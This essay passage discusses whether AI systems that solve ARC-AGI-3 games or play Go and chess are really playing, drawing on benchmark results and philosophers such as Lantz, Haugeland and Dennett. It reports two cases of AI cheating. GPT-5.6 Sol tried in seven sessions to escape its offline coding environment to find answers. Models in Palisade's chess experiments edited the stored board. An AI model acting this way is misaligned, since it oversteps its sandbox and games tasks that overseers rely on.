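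Opus 5 wrote a parser for every game to turn the picture into objects, and it wrote search functions for 23 games. It completed 24 games but wrote a working simulator for only nine, so it completed at least 15 without a program containing all the rules. In those games, it may have kept some of the rules in fragments of code or notes, and others only in its internal activity.

A model can apparently do without a complete written theory of the game if it can look up what happened earlier. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, cites research in which a model kept a log of its play and searched it for the relevant parts. This set-up scored about as well as Schema and another specialised harness, but used less than a quarter as many tokens, the units of text that models process.

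A small network can also learn mechanics without writing anything down. Onoda and colleagues built WARC, a network of 35 million parameters that predicts the game's next picture and adjusts its weights after every move. Copying the last picture would get 98.8% of the cells right, so the researchers scored only the cells that a mechanic had changed. In new games, WARC predicted 69.1% of those cells correctly, compared with 18.4% when the researchers froze its weights. It learned to predict about four in five mechanics reliably but often needed dozens of examples, whereas a written rule such as "a button rearranges the tiles" can apply to every button and layout as soon as a model writes it.

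### Does the model or the harness understand the game?

The case for crediting a score to the harness is strongest when people have built knowledge of the game into it. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet argues that a general intelligence should not need people to prepare it for a task that ordinary humans can do without help.

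Schema and the Algebraic World Model contain no rules for any particular game, so this objection does not apply to them in the same way, but they do impose a method. The Algebraic World Model prevents the language model from continuing until it has dealt with every contradiction, and a model working without the harness might ignore one. When such a system revises a mistaken rule, the language model supplies the new rule, but the harness makes it address the contradiction.

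The Provider Adapter mostly returns what the model has already seen and worked out, and gives no advice about how to investigate a game. We don't count remembering the previous move as part of a chess player's understanding, so Astra's gain from the adapter is poor evidence that it needs somebody else's method. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, eight times Sol's score, with no tools and only a limited memory. This is good evidence that the model itself can work out rules and goals.

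Once a model has written the rules down, other systems can use them. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, describes an agent based on GPT-5.6 that won all 183 public levels and wrote manuals for the games. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using those manuals. The manuals must state the rules quite explicitly, since a different model could play from them. But Gemini, like a general game player, received a description of the games instead of having to discover the rules, so its score shows little about whether it could have worked out the games alone.

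### Written rules and the network behind them

In Schema, the plan comes from running the program, so the written rules clearly affect the moves. In Steiner's terms, these rules are a representation for the system, if the system includes the program. This does not show how the language model itself represents the game, and none of these studies looks inside the network. Researchers who looked inside Othello-GPT found a board, but no statement of the rules.

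Astra's shorthand is harder to interpret than Schema's programs because no software executes it. Astra may use the shorthand to choose moves, or it may choose them in some other way and write the rules as commentary. The text could also leave out much of what matters, since ARC Prize calls the reasoning that the adapter preserves "opaque".

The Standard harness offers a simple way to find out, because the notes there hold much of what the model remembers. Researchers could change one line of Astra's notes mid-game, for example from "grey blocks stop the player" to "the player can push grey blocks". If Astra then walked into a grey block, saw that it did not move and corrected the note, it would be using the written rule as a premise and revising it. If the change made no difference, either the notes would matter less than they seem to, or Astra would have recovered the rule from its record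 of earlier moves. Researchers could distinguish between these two explanations by hiding that record.

### No one on the other side

Players also can't break the rules of these games, as they can in chess. A chess player can illegally move a bishop like a rook, but in ARC-AGI-3 pressing a key does only what the program makes it do. The rules are more like laws of physics in this respect. A perfect score therefore doesn't show whether a model respects rules that it could break.

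Berman's test did include a restriction of that kind outside the games, since the coding environment had no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% in the same set-up. In seven of its 25 sessions, it tried to get out of the environment and look for answers online, which Opus 5 never did.

The games also reveal very little about how a model treats an opponent. Onoda and colleagues classified 69 recurring mechanics in 20 of the public games, using recordings that stop when the player first completes the second level. They found 31 direct effects of a key or click, 21 counters, 10 effects that follow from another change, 6 that happen when objects touch, and only one figure that moves on its own. Later levels may contain more such figures, but every game is deterministic and waits for the player to act, so a player can predict a figure's moves with one more rule like the others, without considering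 whether it wants anything.

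## Whether a system that plays well is playing a game

A model that works out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game, as the best ones do in ARC-AGI-3, has passed most of the tests researchers set for game-playing machines. Some people would still deny that it is playing, because they think a player has to recognise the game as a game, care about its rules, accept them voluntarily or know what it is doing.

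### A very large strategy card

The game designer Frank Lantz argued in a 2024 essay that no existing AI can play a game. The central example is a card printed with the best move for every situation in blackjack. The card isn't playing blackjack, but a person who follows it is. From there, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The card holds a strategy, a complete description of which moves to make under which conditions.
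2. Strategies don't play games. Players do, and they use strategies.
3. A player can pick the game out from other things, and so can decide to enter it, notice how it is going and change strategy.
4. The card can, in a crude sense, distinguish a dealer's 6 from a 7, but it can't distinguish blackjack from gin rummy.
5. A Go program is also a complete set of instructions for choosing moves, only far larger, and it is stuck inside Go as the card is stuck inside blackjack.
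6. So the Go program does not play Go.

The first two steps prove less than they seem to. Any player's habits, including a human champion's, can be written down as a strategy. A Go program also reads the board and chooses a move, while a card does nothing until somebody reads it. The comparison between them works only if the program lacks the abilities in the third step.

Lantz's own example of a blackjack dealer supports the view that the program is a player. The dealer must stand on 17, and if she forgets, the players can stop the game and have the mistake corrected. Lantz concludes that she is part of the rules and not a player. But KataGo can choose among hundreds of moves under the rules of Go, and nobody can have a move corrected just because it was bad.

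The casino, by contrast, does seem to Lantz to be playing. It offers the game voluntarily, sets the stakes, notices the results and can quit. A machine can have some of these abilities without the others. A general game player can distinguish chess from draughts by their descriptions but can't decline to play either. AlphaGo resigned the one game it lost to Lee Sedol after its estimated chance of winning dropped too low, so it detected that it was losing. Lantz does not say which abilities are essential, but counts a small child who barely understands the rules and a dog playing fetch as players, so the standard can't require much knowledge of rules.

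Lantz takes the amateur victories over KataGo as evidence that the program can't see the game. On this view, KataGo's developers behave more like players than KataGo does, because they notice the losses, care about them and decide to do something. But an engineer could automate much of this with a routine that has no concept of a game and just retrains the program on every game it loses. A program that did have the concept could still misjudge a surrounded loop of stones.

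The argument applies much less well to language models. They can explain how blackjack differs from gin rummy, suggest another game or refuse to play. Some models in Palisade's chess experiments were not confined to playing chess. They treated the match as a file on a computer and altered the stored board.

What a model writes about a game may have little to do with how it plays. GPT-4 could explain the rules of chess but often broke them. In such a model, one process might describe the game while another chooses the moves. Researchers could test this by letting a model leave one game for another and checking whether its choices match its stated opinions of the two games.

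### Judging games before playing them

People can form an opinion of a game without playing it. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this with 121 two-player variants of tic-tac-toe, nearly all of them new to the participants. In one, seven in a row wins on a ten-by-ten board, and in another, the first player can't win with a diagonal.

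About 20 people judged each game from its rules and an empty board. One group of 238 estimated the chance of a draw, d, and the first player's chance of winning if there was no draw, w. The researchers combined these into the first player's expected payoff:

payoff = (1 − d) × (2w − 1).

A payoff of 1 means that the first player always wins, −1 that the second player always wins, and 0 that neither has an advantage. If someone expects half the games to be draws and the first player to win 60% of the rest, the payoff is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1.

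The team compared people's estimates with those of several programs that played the games against themselves. The program that matched people best, the Intuitive Gamer, looks only one move ahead and gives each move a score:

score = 2^(1 − e) + 2^a + 2^b,

where e is the distance from the centre, a is the length of the player's own line that the move extends, and b is the length of the opponent's line that it blocks. Small adjustments make completing a line worth more than stopping one. The program usually picks moves with high scores, and it estimates the payoff from only six imagined games.

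The table shows agreement as R², the share of variation between games that two sets of estimates have in common. The researchers could work out or closely estimate the result of best play for 78 of the games.

| Source of the estimates | Agreement with people (121 games) | Agreement with best play (78 games) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.82 (one half of the group with the other) | 0.62 |
| Intuitive Gamer | 0.81 | 0.69 |
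| Search about five moves deep | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Random moves | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The Intuitive Gamer's fairness judgments matched people's about as well as one half of the group's matched the other half's. It did worse when the researchers removed either its attempts to build lines or its attempts to block them. This suggests that people judge fairness by imagining two players who each want to win and try to stop the other.

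Another 246 people rated how much fun the games would be. The balance and length of the imagined games, and how much a thoughtful player would gain over a random one, accounted for most of the predictable differences in these ratings. Their combined R² was 0.57, and any model could be expected to reach at most about 0.60. The highest-rated game was on a five-by-five board where three in a row loses.

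Such opinions also seem to affect whether people keep playing. In 1,808 matches between first-time players, players offered a draw 142 times, and their opponents refused 59 of those offers. Players were somewhat more willing to continue if other people had rated the game as fun, though this analysis was exploratory.

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to language models in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, sampling each model 20 times per game. Models that answered without reasoning agreed poorly with people. Reasoning models came much closer on fairness, approaching the 0.82 agreement that people reached with each other. OpenAI's o3 matched people best, while GPT-5 matched them less well because its answers were closer to best play (R² of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for o3 and 0.62 for people). Reasoning models were also generally closer to people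 on fun, but more advanced models were not consistently better.

One of the 121 games was tic-tac-toe with the goal reversed. With best play it is a draw, so the correct payoff is 0. GPT-5's average estimate was 0.39 at low reasoning effort, 0.30 at medium and 0.00 at high, while people's average was −0.03. Given enough reasoning, the model could work out the consequences of the new goal before making a move, which the tic-tac-toe lookup table could not do.

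The three models that showed their reasoning often compared the new game with familiar ones such as Connect Four. By o3's count, they did so in 77% to 83% of their answers about fairness and at least 94% of their answers about fun. This is good evidence against the claim that language models can't distinguish one game from another. It is weaker evidence that they imagine playing, since they wrote out sequences of moves in only 15% to 44% of the answers about fairness. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

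Language models can also change games. *CoBG* (2026) describes a system, tested on 207 games, that learned from player reviews to write, criticise and revise board-game rulebooks. *MeepleLM* (2026) uses a language model as a playtester that simulates how different kinds of player react. People do not always judge their own inventions well. In *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process* (2025), people who invented games generally expected them to be fun, but their ratings barely correlated with the Intuitive Gamer's predictions.

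In all these studies, someone asked the model for its opinion. The studies show that a model can assess a game from outside, which is part of what Lantz requires, but not that it would use that assessment to decide whether to play.

### Holding the pieces to the rules

The philosopher John Haugeland held that playing chess requires two kinds of skill, not just the ability to recognise the game. Mundane skills include recognising a rook, moving it and seeing that a king is in check. Constitutive skills let a player tell whether what happens on the board follows the rules. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* sets out this account and criticises it.

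Suppose a player sees a bishop on a dark square and, two moves later, sees the same bishop on a light one. These observations conflict only because bishops move diagonally and so stay on squares of one colour. The player can conclude that somebody knocked the piece or made an illegal move. A player who instead decided that bishops can switch colours would never catch such mistakes.

Haugeland concluded that players must be committed to the rules, with "a resolve not to stand for it" when the pieces break them. Players must find out what went wrong and fix it, or give up the game. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, which draws on Haugeland, similarly holds that genuine rule-following requires resilience.

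Brian Cantwell Smith developed a related view in the 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Smith calls what computers do now "reckoning" and reserves "judgment" for thought that is committed to getting the world right. A reader commenting on Lantz's essay points out that Smith was describing what a machine would need for judgment, not arguing that no machine could have it.

At chess, a machine that met this standard would behave in several specific ways:

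- It would notice a position that could not have arisen legally, even if its own mistake had produced it.
- It would look for the fault instead of simply choosing the best move from there.
- It would correct the fault even when the fault helped it and nobody else had noticed.
- If it couldn't repair the game, it would stop instead of carrying on under different rules.

An ordinary chess engine fails on the second point, because it will choose a move in almost any position someone sets up. The software that rejects illegal moves does detect violations, but it would enforce any other rules in the same way.

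The Algebraic World Model from the ARC-AGI-3 experiments comes closer in one way, because it makes a language model resolve every contradiction between its rules and the record of play. But the language model does this by changing its rules, whereas a chess player who sees an illegal move keeps the rules and rejects the move.

That difference bears on an objection in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*. Haugeland held that changing one's constitutive skills changes the game. But someone still working out what the game is can be wrong about its rules, and correcting the mistake brings them into line with the game they were already playing. Players of ARC-AGI-3 are in this position, so they should be committed to finding the right rules rather than to the first ones they guess.

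Commitment to the rules also seems too much to require of every player. Cheaters don't hold themselves to the rules, though they may insist that their opponents do. If Gaylord Perry was playing baseball while throwing illegal spitballs, a machine could also play without commitment in Haugeland's sense. The requirement better describes respecting a game than playing one.

Researchers could test a language model for this kind of respect. Partway through a chess game, they could move one of its opponent's pieces to a worse square without mentioning it. A model that pointed out the change would be giving up an advantage to keep the game fair. The researchers could then make the advantage larger, for example by making the change decide the game, to see whether the model still pointed it out. Training in honesty might produce the same behaviour, so they would also need to check whether the model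 objected to changes unrelated to the rules, such as a different colour for the board.

### Wanting to win as the best prediction

Daniel Dennett, who described the program that got its queen out early, thought that wanting to win requires much less. He said that people can predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance), from how its program works (the design stance), or from the assumption that it knows the position and wants to win (the intentional stance). Someone who takes the intentional stance works out the best move and expects the computer to play it. For a human playing against a strong program, this is usually the only practical method.

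Dennett held that if we can predict a system's behavior reliably and in detail by treating it as having a goal, there is no further question about whether it really has that goal. On this view, a program that is best predicted as wanting to win does want to win, even if nothing inside it represents winning.

This doesn't give every program the same goal. Anyone who expected the random-play version of Othello-GPT to choose strong moves would predict it badly, because it learned from games of random moves. The CoinRun agents are easier to predict if we assume they want to reach the end of the level than if we assume they want the coin. Assuming that KataGo wants to win almost always works, but an opponent who knows about its trouble with loops can better predict the games where loops appear.

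One failure of this kind need not rule out the goal, since a player can want to win and still blunder. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* makes a similar point about beliefs. People's beliefs nearly always contain some inconsistencies, so hardly anyone would have beliefs if having them required perfect rationality.

A harder problem is deciding which situations should count. We can predict the two tic-tac-toe programs equally well by assuming they want to win, until someone changes the goal. A defender of Dennett can include changed games in the behaviour to be predicted, but the answer then depends on how many changes are included and whether the system could have known about them.

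Another reply in favour of machines is that the rules of chess give the pieces their meaning. A knight is a knight because of how it moves and captures, so a bottle cap can replace a lost one. Unlike the word "tree", the piece does not need to refer to anything outside the rules. A program that correctly tracks what each piece can do therefore misses nothing about its meaning in chess. This is a good answer to the objection that game programs only shuffle meaningless symbols, but it does not explain why anyone would want to checkmate a king.

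Ludwig Wittgenstein's work suggests that tracking the rules might still not be enough, because rules depend on a shared practice. Wittgenstein imagined a god who creates a copy of part of England that exists for only two minutes. In it, someone does exactly what an English mathematician does while calculating. Wittgenstein asked whether we should say this person is calculating, since we could imagine a past and future for those two minutes that would make us describe the activity quite differently.

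By the same reasoning, a Go program running alone in an otherwise empty universe might not be playing Go. But people arrange real Go programs' matches, check their moves and settle disputes about the results. One could still argue that a player must take part in this practice, for instance by accepting correction. A language model can do that to some extent, but KataGo can't. Probing a network can't settle whether such a practice exists around it.

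### Forced players and players who don't know

Suits requires players to have a "lusory attitude", which means accepting the rules for the sake of playing. This requirement seems to exclude machines more directly. But if Reiland is right that the forced contestants in *Squid Game* are playing, a player need not have that attitude or care about the game for its own sake.

A computer-chess tournament would also qualify under Reiland's revised definition. Its organisers put the rules in force so that the programs can play chess, and the programs do not have to accept anything.

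A game's rules can apply to something without making it a player. Dice do not play Monopoly, for example, because they do not try to achieve anything. Suits called people who take part in a game without trying to win "triflers", and held that they are not really playing it. The random-play version of Othello-GPT is at best a trifler, whereas KataGo tries to win, at least in Dennett's sense.

Suits's condition that the rules prohibit more efficient means has no practical effect on KataGo, because the program can't pick up its opponent's stones. A language model with access to the stored board has a quicker way to "win", so the rules forbid something it could do. Such models sometimes cheat, but when they follow the rules, they can be showing restraint.

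Another argument is that Suits's conditions leave out knowledge. A young child might copy older children and accept whatever goal and rules they accept, without knowing what these are. Even if all the child's movements happened to fit the game, we would more naturally say that the child was mimicking it than playing it. The child lacks enough access to the goal and the permitted means for these to guide the child's behaviour reliably. Players don't have to memorise all of this, since they can consult a rulebook or rely on a referee.

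Some machines meet this condition fairly easily. A general game player has the rulebook, and a chess engine has a routine that lists legal moves and a way to recognise checkmate. The condition concerns the goal and the rules rather than strategy, so KataGo's misjudgement of loops and the Nim networks' failure to learn the nim-sum do not count against them.

Chess-GPT is more like the child. It learned to continue the games of people who were trying to win, and nothing in Karvonen's experiments shows that the goal of winning guides its moves. The CoinRun agents do pursue a goal, but it is the wrong one.

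### What requires caring or consciousness

Representing a game means having internal information about its state, rules or goal that affects the choice of moves. Caring about the game means, at least, being willing to give something up to win or to keep it fair. Being conscious of the game means playing feels like something to the player. A machine could represent a game without caring about it, and it might care in this minimal sense without feeling anything.

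The knowledge condition requires representation, although part of that representation can be in a rulebook. Dennett's view requires a reliable pattern of behaviour, which a system could produce without a separate internal item for the goal. Haugeland and Smith require caring. If this commitment means noticing violations and refusing to tolerate them, even when doing so puts the machine at a disadvantage, experiments can test for it. If the outcome must also matter to the machine for its own sake, behaviour alone may not show whether it does.

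Lantz requires a player to represent the game as one thing among others and to care about it, and comes close to requiring consciousness too. Lantz suggests that consciousness may have evolved to keep intelligence from getting stuck inside games. The essay ends with the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who finds classical chess "stressful and boring", as an example of someone who isn't stuck. No experiment on a game program has tested for feelings such as boredom.

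But Lantz's casino can't be bored. It counts as a player because it chooses to offer blackjack, watches the results and changes its strategy. It even meets much of Haugeland's standard, since casinos spend a lot of money catching cheats. If the casino is playing, a player does not itself have to be conscious.

One could reply that the casino's employees are conscious, and that they notice things and make decisions for it. Suppose the owners gradually replaced the employees with software that set the stakes, caught the cheats and closed the tables that lost money. The casino would still do everything that made it seem like a player to Lantz. Anyone who thought it had stopped playing would have to explain what the employees' consciousness had contributed to its playing.
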